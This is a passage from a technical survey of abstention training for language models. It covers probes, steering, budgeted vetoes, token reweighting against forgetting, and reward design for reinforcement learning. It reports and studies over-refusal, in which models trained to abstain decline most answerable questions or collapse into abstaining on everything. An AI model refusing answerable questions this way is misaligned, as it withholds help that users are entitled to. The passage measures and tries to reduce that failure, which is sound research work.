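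The other columns show that every method made the model decline at least three times as many answerable questions as before, which task accuracy doesn't capture. Rehearsal did worst, with a model that declined nearly everything in these tests. Its F1 of about 67% on each is almost exactly what a model would get by refusing every question. Yet its HotpotQA accuracy barely fell, so it seems to have learned to answer questions that look like HotpotQA and decline the rest. On FalseQA, refusal tuning raised the refusal rates for both answerable and unanswerable questions and narrowed the gap between them from 23 points to 21, so the model became more cautious there without getting better at telling the questions apart.

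Restoration separated the two kinds better than most alternatives, though not on every test. On the three balanced tests, it raised the average gap between the two kinds from 18 points to 30, about the same as ORPO's 31. On the other two, SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions, it widened the gap from 51 points to 61, the largest improvement of any method. On FalseQA, however, the gap shrank from 23 points to 18.

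Removing parts of the method shows that both stages matter. Averaged over all five tests, the gap was 31 points before any repair, 43 with the full method, and 33 without the correction. Restoring randomly chosen neurons instead gave 36 with the correction and 23 without it, which is worse than no repair. When the selection ignored the task score *s*task, HotpotQA accuracy fell to 28.3%, so the score protects the new skill.

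The paper measures only the trained task and honesty, not coding, general mathematics or instruction following. In principle, one could reverse the selection after abstention training, restoring neurons that matter for mathematics but little for abstaining, though the paper doesn't test this.

### Reading the decision from a frozen model

If a model's internal state already shows whether a question has an answer, a system can use that signal to decide when to abstain, without changing the weights. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 questions with passages, half of them answerable. At one middle layer, they took the difference between the average internal states for the answerable and unanswerable questions, which gave them a direction. For a new question, the system measures how far the internal state lies along that direction and abstains if the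 score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

They compared this with a LoRA correction trained to make the same judgement, and with simply asking the model whether the passage was sufficient. The figures are the share of correct judgements, averaged over four reading-comprehension data sets:

| Method | Tested on the data set it learned from | Tested on a different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model (no training) | 71.3% | 71.3% |
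| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| LoRA classifier | 91.2% | 68.9% |

LoRA won easily on familiar data but fell below the untrained model on unfamiliar data. The same reversal appeared in three other models. This resembles the pattern in R-Tuning, where the tendency to refuse carried over to new subjects better than the ability to tell when to refuse.

The comparison favours the fixed direction in one respect, because Luo, He and colleagues adjusted its threshold for each new data set but made no such adjustment for LoRA. They set the threshold at the median score of the set's questions, which works because exactly half were unanswerable. If only 5% were unanswerable, a median threshold would make the model decline half of all questions, including at least 47% of the answerable ones. A real system would need to estimate how often its users ask unanswerable questions, or choose the threshold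 some other way.

The full system, YOPO, adds a small trained network that adjusts the frozen model's internal state to improve its answers. The adjustment blurs the signal measured along the direction, so a second small network learns to undo it before the measurement. That network trains on pairs of internal states, with and without the adjustment, and needs no labels. On the 7B model, the share of questions the system handled correctly, by answering or abstaining, rose from 62% to 85% on RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents. On the hardest set, a version of the multi-step question collection MuSiQue, it fell slightly from 50.8% to 50.4%.

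The added network can change the model's answers even though the model's weights are frozen. On a 1.5B model, a network trained for a reasoning task cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from 73.6% to 69.9%. Unlike an error caused by fine-tuning, this loss disappears when the operator switches the network off.

### Steering towards abstention

A system can also steer a frozen model's internal state towards abstaining. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an internal state into a small number of active "features" from a large dictionary. The researchers compared questions the model had correctly declined with ones it had correctly answered, and picked three features that were more active for each group. While the model reads a prompt, their method strengthens the abstention features and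 weakens the answering ones. A gate makes this steering stronger when the abstention features are already active, which should limit the effect on ordinary questions.

| Test and model | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA, questions about images (LLaVA 1.6 7B) | 37.5% → 31.5% | 33.2% → 50.3% |
| Mathematics in AbstentionBench (Qwen3.5-2B) | 71.3% → 69.2% | 71.0% → 88.2% |

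The trade-off was good on mathematics, where steering gained 17 points and lost two. A far simpler method, rejecting answers whose tokens had low probability, came close, with 68.9% and 84.9%. On image questions, steering lost six points, about a sixth of the model's correct answers.

Steering also performed poorly on some kinds of question. In one test, each multiple-choice question was paired with a copy that lacked the correct option. The steered model answered the original and declined the copy in 30.2% of pairs, compared with 41.3% for rejecting low-probability answers. On MuSiQue, steering slightly worsened the balance between answering and abstaining. Features chosen from mismatched images and questions seem to detect mismatches but not other reasons for abstaining. Steering also changes the state from which the model generates its reply, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong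 one as well as into a refusal.

### A veto with a budget

The most conservative design keeps the model frozen and can only replace its answer with an abstention. Zhang's ReFrain does this with a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model already fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions about images. A linear probe uses the model's scores for its first output token to estimate whether the question has a valid answer. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system picks "none of the above".

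A veto on a frozen model can turn a correct answer into an abstention, but not into a wrong answer. It can't correct wrong answers either, so accuracy on answerable questions can't rise above the frozen model's. Accuracy falls by the share of answerable questions that the model gets right and the veto rejects. If the model answers 80% of them correctly and the veto rejects 5% of those correct answers, accuracy falls by four percentage points.

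The threshold comes from a budget. Zhang set aside a calibration set and chose the strictest threshold that rejected no more than a fixed share of correct answers there. On 5,626 new answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model, no veto | 0 | 0 | 54.6% |
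| Veto, budget of 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| Veto, budget of 0.5% | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |
| Veto, budget of 1% | 70 | 0 | 82.9% |
| Same probe, default threshold | 298 | 0 | 92.2% |
| Plain abstention fine-tuning | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |

Correct answers are protected by choosing the threshold based on a count of lost answers, not by freezing the weights alone. With the classifier's default threshold, the same probe on the same frozen model lost twice as many correct answers as fine-tuning did. At the levels of abstention that fine-tuning reached, the veto would probably lose a similar number, so its clear advantage is at lower levels of abstention. The budget is also approximate, since the 1% setting lost 1.24% of the new questions. For a budget of zero, Zhang proves that the chance of losing any correct answer in a new group of questions about one image is at most 1 in 184, provided the new images come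 from the same source as the 183 calibration groups.

Abstention fine-tuning also erased recently learned answers at a higher rate. Task training had corrected 57 of the original model's wrong answers. Abstention fine-tuning kept 23 of these corrections, and the veto with a 0.5% budget kept 55.

The probe worked less well after task training. With a budget of zero, it declined 67.9% of unanswerable questions on the original model and 61.9% on the task-trained one. The signal for abstaining still survived task training, as *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* would predict.

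On a separate set of science diagrams, with all thresholds fixed beforehand, the two approaches were closer. The veto with a 0.5% budget lost none of 836 correct answers and raised correct abstention from 21.7% to 66.1%. Plain fine-tuning reached 71.0%, lost four correct answers and corrected five wrong ones, so it did better if only totals count.

Zhang tested only multiple-choice questions about images, and a veto trained on those might reject a request for a poem or a program. A trainer can guard against that with little effort by adding coding, mathematics and writing tasks to the calibration set, because setting the threshold requires only requests that the model already handles correctly. The same budget would then apply to general capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues instead used a tuned copy of the model to judge the untuned model's answers, and its threshold could be set with the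 same data.

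## Learning rate, training length and token weighting

In the previous section, whether LoRA looked better than full fine-tuning depended on the learning rate, which sets how far the model's weights move at each training step. Training length is the number of steps, and token weights set how much each word of a target reply influences a step.

The main experiments on these settings used domain fine-tuning, which trains a model to do better at a subject such as medicine or mathematics. Their results apply to abstention training only by analogy. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a domain cut general-ability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average.

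### How far the weights move

Suppose training changes the weights by a total of Δ. The loss on some other ability, such as algebra, then changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{algebra}} \approx \langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{algebra}},\,\Delta\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where *H* describes how sharply the algebra loss curves around the starting model. If the starting model is already good at algebra, it sits near the lowest point of that loss, so the gradient is small and the second term dominates. That term grows with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the damage. This is true whichever method moved the weights, which is why the size of the total change may matter more than the choice of method.

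AdamW, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the size of the gradient. Over 10,000 steps, a weight can move about 0.01 at a learning rate of 1e-6 and about 0.05 at 5e-6. If every weight moved that far, and damage grew with the square of the distance, the higher rate would do 25 times the damage.

Teaching a model to abstain may require only a small change to it. "I don't know" is a few tokens long, and usually only the first would have low probability under the starting model, since the rest are easy to predict after "I". In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, 60 updates were enough to recover much of a model's lost honesty. But learning the phrase is easier than learning when to use it, and the refusal-tuned model in that study also declined most answerable questions. Stopping as soon as refusals appear limits the damage to other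 abilities, but it may leave the model poor at distinguishing when to refuse.

### A smaller learning rate

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested learning rates on three tasks. MedCalc consists of medical calculations, such as converting doses, and its training examples include worked reasoning. ESCI involves classifying a product as an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. MetaMathQA has 395,000 mathematics examples. The researchers used Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and also trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on MetaMathQA.

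The paper measures general ability as the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval scores, leaving out any test on which the starting model scored below 50%. It shows the starting models' scores only in charts, but under this rule each average was at least 50% before training. After 20 passes through MedCalc at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 33% and Gemma 3 4B averaged 27%, so they lost at least 17 and 23 percentage points, respectively.

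A learning rate of 1e-6 avoided much of this loss and reached similar accuracy on MedCalc. For DeepSeek-Coder on MetaMathQA, the best rate was instead 5e-6, and 5e-7 was too low for the model to learn the mathematics well. The higher rate that caused the loss did less harm on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU than on mathematics and coding tests, so a trainer who checked only MMLU could choose a rate that is too high.

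Lin and colleagues support the result with a bound on the damage. In simplified form, if training improves the new task by an amount *G* over *T* equal steps, the loss of general ability is at most about

$$aG + \frac{bG^2}{T}$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. Taking more, smaller steps shrinks the second term but not the first, so a low learning rate can't remove the damage completely. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the actual damage falls.

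A second result is that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√*s*, where *s* is the number of tokens per example to which the model gives low probability. If a worked solution has 25 such tokens and a refusal has one, the largest safe step for the refusal would be five times as large. This is consistent with the ESCI experiments, where learning rates of 1e-6 and 5e-6 both did little harm when the targets were bare labels without reasoning. Refusals are also short, but the answered examples in the same data set may not be.

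The best training length also depends on what the model has to learn. At a learning rate of one millionth, Gemma 3 4B reached its best MedCalc score around the twelfth pass. Qwen2.5-3B had learned nearly all the low-probability tokens by the second pass, when almost none still had a probability below 5%. If abstention depends on one such token, a model may learn the refusal early, and later passes would mostly just change the model further. A trainer should therefore check the attempt rate and a few general tests during training instead of copying the number of passes from a domain recipe.

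### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

When a low rate isn't enough, Lin and colleagues propose token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR). It reduces the influence of tokens that the model finds unlikely:

$$w = \max\left(p^{1/\tau},\ 0.01\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TALR}} = \text{average of } w\cdot\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a target token, *w* is that token's weight, and τ controls how sharply the weight falls. The average covers every target token in the batch. The trainer sets τ to the median of the examples' average losses in the batch. The floor of 0.01 keeps every token in the training.

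Suppose the target is "The conversion factor is 3", and the starting model expects a different number. If this sentence's average loss is also the median for its batch, τ is 0.88:

| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| conversion | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| factor | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
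| 3 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.012 | 0.05 |

The "3" makes up 89% of the ordinary loss but only 10% of the weighted loss. The model still learns the "3", but slowly at first. The trainer recomputes the weights at every step, so if the probability of "3" rose to 0.5, its weight would rise to about 0.45 at the same τ.

A badly chosen τ can stop the model from learning. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B reached at most 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 57.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The tokens that damage general capabilities often also carry the new knowledge.

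### Five remedies compared

Lin and colleagues compared TALR with four other remedies. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. Model averaging blends the tuned weights with the starting weights after training. FLOW gives more weight to whole examples that the starting model finds easy, and sets those weights once, before training. The fourth is LoRA. These are averages over Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B after training on MedCalc at five millionths:

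| Method | MedCalc | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| L2 regularisation | 55.5% | 39.5% |
| LoRA | 26.6% | 48.3% |
| Model averaging | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| FLOW | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| TALR | 54.2% | 50.2% |

TALR preserved 12 points more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning and lost less than two points on MedCalc. Its advantage in general ability varied by model, at 22 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 7 or 8 for the other two. On Gemma, FLOW was slightly better than TALR on both measures. Model averaging preserved the most general ability but lost more than a quarter of the MedCalc score, which might be acceptable for a behaviour as simple as abstaining. LoRA learned little at this learning rate, as expected from the previous section, so its results are not a fair test of the method.

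At a learning rate of one millionth, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as TALR. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend lowering the learning rate first and reweighting tokens only if the task needs a higher rate. In their tests, a weak KL penalty made almost no difference at any of three rates.

### Holding back where the model is confident

A model can give a token low probability because it spreads probability over many possible next tokens (high entropy) or because it concentrates probability on a different token (low entropy). *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the forgetting to the second case, and calls these tokens "confident conflicts". In a first experiment, leaving out tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated the loss of general ability.

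Their full method, EAFT, keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the model's uncertainty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_{t}\frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\log p_t$$

*H*ₜ is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens. The weight is 1 if all 20 are equally likely and close to 0 if one of them has nearly all the probability.

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions. The table gives each model's average on three mathematics tests and its average on MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese-language test of what pronouns refer to. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores.

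| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.3 / 81.1 | 43.8 / 84.8 | 34.5 / 76.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 / 76.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 |
| KL penalty | 69.0 / 79.6 | 53.6 / 80.9 | 36.7 / 70.6 |
| FLOW | 69.2 / 79.1 | 65.4 / 82.4 | 40.4 / 71.4 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / 80.1 | 65.5 / 83.8 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

Of the methods compared, EAFT preserved the most general ability in all three models. The best evidence is from the 32-billion-parameter model, which gained nearly 22 points in mathematics and lost only one point of general ability. Qwen3-4B had little left to learn, so its result is weaker evidence of whether EAFT holds back learning. Nearly all of EAFT's advantage on Qwen3-4B came from the Chinese test, and its IFEval score was only 0.6 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. GLM4-9B lost more than nine points on MMLU even with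 EAFT.

The comparison used a single learning rate of 1e-5, ten times the rate that Lin and colleagues recommend for most of their tasks, so it doesn't show whether EAFT would beat ordinary fine-tuning at a lower rate. Diao and colleagues also picked each method's checkpoint by its average over all the tests, including the general ones, which probably makes the losses in general capability look smaller. They report poor results for TALR, but those results may not reflect the published method, because they describe it as focusing on hard tokens when it does the opposite.

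### Leaving out surprising tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. Before training, they run the starting model over the targets and exclude from the loss every token it gives a probability below 40% (a perplexity, or inverse probability, above 2.5). This excludes 20% to 24% of the tokens.

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on 374 short Python problems lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 18.5% and its IFEval score from 73.7% to 68.8%. With the surprising (low-probability) tokens left out, the fine-tuned model scored 75.4% on GSM8K and 73.8% on IFEval.

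Wu and colleagues also measured the total size of the weight change. The table compares it with the average relative change in score on four other tests, covering mathematics, science questions and database queries:

| Training targets | Llama 3 8B: size | Llama 3 8B: other tests | Gemma 2 2B: size | Gemma 2 2B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 17.75 | −34.7% | 5.69 | −38.2% |
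| Same solutions, reworded by the model | 7.31 | −5.3% | 5.78 | −3.2% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 6.53 | +3.1% | 4.03 | −8.1% |
| Original solutions, surprising tokens left out | 0.55 | −0.2% | 0.45 | +0.4% |

The smallest changes did almost no harm, as the argument about distance predicts. But the damage also depends on the direction of the change, which the targets largely determine. Gemma's weights moved equally far when trained on the original and reworded solutions, yet the original ones did twelve times the harm. In another experiment, dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to restrain training, kept Llama's change about as small as filtering did, but Llama still lost 3.5% to 11% on the other tests.

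A very low learning rate removed most of the damage here as well. At a rate 200 times lower, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama's performance on the other tests by 1.6% instead of 34.7%, and left its programming score slightly above the starting model's. Filtering still scored higher on programming, but by only about four problems out of 378. Its practical advantage is that it worked at every rate the researchers tried.

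Part of the benefit may come from dropping tokens, regardless of which ones. For Gemma, leaving out a random quarter of the tokens reduced the loss from 38.2% to 8.6%, though its programming score still fell by 15.6%.

### What these methods would do to a refusal

"I don't know" after a question that the model is sure it can answer is exactly the kind of target these methods suppress. Suppose a model answers in a word or two and gives "I" a probability of 0.1% as its first token. For one question it is 98% sure of a single answer, and for another it spreads its probability evenly over 19 cities. The methods would give that "I" these weights, using the same τ as before for TALR:

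| Method | Model is sure of an answer | Model is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| TALR | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAFT | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Leaving out surprising tokens | 0 | 0 |

TALR and the perplexity filter use only the probability of the target, so they would limit training on refusals of both questions. The filter would remove the one token that starts the refusal and leave only the words after it for training, so the model might learn to complete "I don't know" but not to start saying it.

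EAFT would weaken a refusal label wrongly attached to a well-known fact, which should reduce over-refusal, while leaving labels that replace guesses with refusals at nearly full strength. Abstention training needs this distinction, but EAFT would also protect confident mistakes, including the "delusions" described earlier. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against using EAFT to override what a model believes.

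EAFT's advantage could also disappear when the model answers in full sentences. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, a model may be almost certain to begin "Blaine Willenborg was born in" and become uncertain only at the city. A refusal has to begin at the first word, where entropy is low, so EAFT would suppress it even though the model doesn't know the answer. Measuring uncertainty over several complete answers, as CRaFT does, would avoid this problem.

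None of the three papers tests abstention. Wu and colleagues come closest by checking refusals of harmful requests, which barely changed after the Python training (Gemma's refusal rate went from 98.5% to 98.8%). But Gemma's scores on the other tests fell by only 1.7% in that run, so the result is weak evidence about training that does more damage. GRAIT does reweight refusals, but it weights whole examples rather than tokens, and its gains were small. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) leaves out the tokens that most threaten a model's safety behaviour, to keep old refusals rather than teach new ones.

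*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats uncertainty in the opposite way, dropping tokens where the model is uncertain or differs greatly from a reference model. The method was meant to prepare models for later reinforcement learning with little data, and the models performed better after that stage. In abstention training, the same rule could remove refusals of questions the model should decline.

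A trainer could avoid the conflict by giving refusals full weight and applying TALR or the perplexity filter only to answered questions and ordinary instructions, where unlikely tokens often belong to facts the model never learned. Training on such tokens can teach the model to guess.

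## Reward design in reinforcement learning for abstention

In reinforcement learning, the trainer sets a reward for each outcome, since there are no target replies whose tokens could be reweighted. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, so trainers usually give some reward for abstaining too.

### The three-way reward

The simplest version has three levels:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer}\\ c & \text{abstention}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}\qquad 0<c<1$$

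If the model has a chance *p* of getting a question right, answering earns *p* on average and abstaining always earns *c*, so the model should answer when *p* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it should answer any question it has more than a 20% chance of getting right, and with *c* = 0.8, only those it has more than an 80% chance of getting right. Compared with abstaining, a wrong answer loses *c* and a right one gains 1 − *c*. The loss from a wrong answer is therefore a quarter of the gain from a right one when *c* = 0.2, and four times the gain when *c* = 0.8.

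Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance on 40 of them, a 50% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on the other 30. If it follows the rule perfectly, the results are these:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| *c* = 0.2 | 51 | 19 | 30 |
| *c* = 0.8 | 36 | 4 | 60 |

At *c* = 0.8, the model loses a third of its correct answers by abstaining, even if it perfectly estimates its chance of being correct. This loss results from the chosen threshold, and better training cannot remove it. Any further loss comes from errors in those estimates or from damage to the model's skill.

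### Why training can collapse into abstention

Training does not always find the behaviour that the reward favours. The search-trained model in the first section learned to abstain on nearly every question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reproduces the problem in a small maze, where a program can either find its way to a goal or take an open passage to a safe square. The goal is always reachable, so the best policy never uses the safe square. With *c* = 0.1, the program trained with standard methods ignored the safe square and made many errors. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still succeeded sometimes but stopped improving. At 0.3 and above, it soon went to the safe square every time.

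The program gets stuck there because the training signal fades. Standard training raises the average reward, *J* = *p*S + *c p*F, where *p*S is the probability of success, *p*F is the probability of fallback (here, abstention), and *c* is the reward for a fallback. The remaining probability, *p*E, is that of error. The paper proves that as any one of these outcomes approaches certainty, the gradient of *J* shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the other two.

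A toy model with one adjustable score per outcome makes the effect visible. The pull on its success score is *p*S(1 − *J*), which contains *p*S as a factor, so the pull is weakest when successes are rarest. The paper's replacement objective is

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by abstaining. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the objective never becomes indifferent to the disappearance of successes. In gradient terms, the derivative of log *p*S divides by *p*S and cancels the factor that made the signal fade. With *c* = 0.4, and successes and errors equally likely, the toy model gives these values:

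| Chance of abstaining | Pull towards success, average reward | Pull towards success, replacement objective |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.030 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.003 | 0.60 |

At 99% abstention, the replacement pulls about 200 times as hard.

The guarantee covers the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from samples. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, about 85% of batches of 32 replies contain no success to learn from. In the maze with *c* = 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 samples per update still collapsed, but a run with 64 kept some successes.

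### What the replacement teaches

The method built on this objective, GracefulRL, samples a group of replies to each problem and counts the correct ones, *N*S, and the abstentions, *N*F. A correct reply gets the weight

$$\frac{1-c}{N_S+\epsilon}+\frac{c}{N_S+N_F+\epsilon}$$

An abstention gets only the second term, and an error gets nothing. Training then subtracts the group's average weight, so replies above the average become more likely. The constant ε, which was 1 in the language-model runs, keeps the weights from becoming extreme when a count is small. If *c* = 0.4 and a group of 32 replies has 2 correct, 20 abstentions and 10 errors, each correct reply weighs 12.5 times as much as an abstention. With 20 correct replies and 2 abstentions, it weighs only 2.6 times as much, close to the 2.5 of the plain three-way reward.

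The replacement objective also slightly changes the rule for when to attempt a question. Suppose the model's chance *p* of answering a question correctly is fixed, and training can only change how often the model attempts it. The objective is then highest when the model always attempts questions with *p* at or above *c*, and attempts the others a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. At *c* = 0.8, it would attempt a question with a 50% chance two times in five, whereas under the plain reward it would never attempt it. This keeps the model practising on hard problems but leads to some errors. The sampled version is stricter on hopeless problems, because a group with no correct reply gives weight only to abstentions.

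The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and 4B base models, trained on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. With a standard method and *c* = 0.4, the smaller model ended up abstaining on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%. Tying the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate also failed, but by producing too few abstentions. The 4B model's abstention rate rose to about 30%, then fell abruptly to below 0.5% around step 850, and the model finished with 57% errors.

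### One model at several levels of caution

The researchers trained a single model on five values of *c*. They added one of five sentences to every problem and rewarded the reply using the matching value. The sentence for *c* = 0 includes "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure", and the one for 0.8 includes "be quite careful and avoid guessing". An operator can then choose the level of caution by changing the prompt.

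On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, moving the 4B model from the boldest sentence to the most careful one cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered successes by 3.1 percentage points. Successes at the bold setting were at most 20.9%, so the careful setting lost at least one in seven correct answers. The 89% cut in errors is still well worth that loss.

The *c* = 0 setting stands in for ordinary reinforcement learning, but both scores come from the same trained model, so the 3.1 points exclude any harm that joint training did to every setting. The careful setting also fell short of its rule of answering only when the model was at least 80% likely to be right. Following that rule would make the model right on more than 80% of the problems it attempted, but the published rates imply no more than 67%, which is consistent with the hedging built into the objective.

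Between 200 and 800 training steps, the model's success rate rose at every error rate the checkpoints had in common. RLCR, a rival method, has the model state a confidence between 0 and 1, subtracts the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome from the reward, and withholds answers below a chosen confidence. On AIME, RLCR's accuracy instead peaked around step 400 and then fell while its confidence estimates kept improving, because its single reward for both let one improve at the other's expense.

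The abstention learned from mathematics carried over to AbstentionBench to some degree. The researchers ran the 4B model on up to 500 questions from each of the benchmark's 20 datasets. Its average F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 with the *c* = 0.2 sentence to 0.677 with the *c* = 0.8 sentence, against 0.590 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned 4B model. This transfer is notable because the training deliberately included no unanswerable questions. But 44.7% of the test questions were unanswerable, and a model that declined everything would score about 0.62 on that mix, so much of the gain may come from general caution. The scores also don't measure how many correct answers were lost outside mathematics, and the study tested neither coding nor instruction following.

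Rewarding caution can also improve performance on the task. The same study trained a Qwen3-4B chat model to play Minesweeper, where opening a mine loses the game and running out of turns safely counts as the fallback. With no reward for the fallback, the model solved 67.4% of 500 new boards and hit a mine or made an invalid move on 17.0%. With a fallback reward of *c* = 0.5, it solved 77.4% and made those errors on 6.0%. The researchers suspect that careful play leads to boards that are easier to finish. This advantage may not extend to ordinary abstention, where the model answers in one reply and has no later moves to benefit.

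### Penalising needless refusals

The three-way reward gives every abstention the same score, whereas the reward for Abstain-R1 depends on whether the question has an answer. The training data must therefore correctly label which questions are answerable. On an answerable question, Liang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable one, they gave 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a small judge model classified the reply as identifying the missing information. They added 1 for any reply in the right format.

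These numbers imply a different rule, in which the threshold for abstaining rises with the penalty for a needless refusal. Suppose the model would solve the question half the time if the question had an answer, and would identify the missing information 80% of the time if it did not. With no penalty, abstaining earns more reward on average when the model thinks the question is more than 37% likely to be unanswerable. The threshold rises to 54% with a penalty of 0.5 and to 64% with a penalty of 1. The reward also encourages guessing, because if the model is sure that a question has an answer but doesn't know it, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" loses 1. Abstain-R1's training therefore encourages abstaining on unanswerable questions but discourages it on answerable questions when the model doesn't know the answer.

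Before reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B starting model on 4,600 worked examples of answers and refusals written by DeepSeek-V3. They then removed or changed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: missing information named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
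| No penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No reward for naming the missing information | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |

The penalty changed accuracy by 11 points, almost entirely by changing how many questions the model attempted. Models with penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 were right on 72%, 74% and 72% of the questions they attempted. The penalty did little to help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The percentage of unanswerable questions it declined plus the percentage of answerable ones it attempted was 146 without a penalty and 148 with the full penalty. The penalty mostly shifted the balance between declining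 unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, to a point that most users would prefer.

Increasing the penalty from 0.5 to 1 should have made the model abstain less on both kinds of question, but the model declined slightly more unanswerable ones. A difference this small probably reflects variation between training runs.

Skipping the supervised stage gave the highest sum, 153, and the fewest needless refusals. But that model seldom explained what was missing, and it was right on only 61% of the questions it attempted. The supervised stage seems to have taught the model to give explanations and improved its accuracy.

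On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice set outside the training data, accuracy barely changed, from 52.9% to 53.3%, and needless refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. Liang and colleagues tested question answering, including mathematics, but not programming, writing or instruction following. *DeclineCraft*'s comparison, described earlier, suggests that the prompt template accounts for much of the improvement in refusals.

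### Rewarding agreement among samples

An and Xu's method, FISCORE, uses the consistency of a model's answers to decide when to reward abstention. It samples ten replies to each question, each containing an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counted as an abstention. A separate language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. A reply whose answer is in a group of five or more gets a reward of 1 if it includes "sure", and a reply whose answer is in a smaller group gets 1 if it includes "unsure". If six replies place Lion Air's headquarters in Jakarta, three in Surabaya and one in Medan, the six Jakarta replies are rewarded for "sure" and the other four for "unsure".

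The confidence reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so training adds a second reward for correct answers. Without the second reward, the model abstained on almost everything, because low-confidence wrong answers marked "unsure" reliably earn the confidence reward. The second reward does not fix the opposite weakness. If six of the ten replies agree on a wrong city, the confidence reward still rewards them for expressing certainty, which reinforces the confident mistakes called delusions in an earlier section.

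An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct only on Pararel, their set of simple relational facts. The table shows results on two other question sets. The tuned models' shares of wrong answers are estimated from the published F1 scores, assuming these models gained no new correct answers. The model in the third row was trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but its reward was based on a single uncertainty score for the whole group of replies.

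| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.4% | 31.6% | 37.1% | 62.9% |
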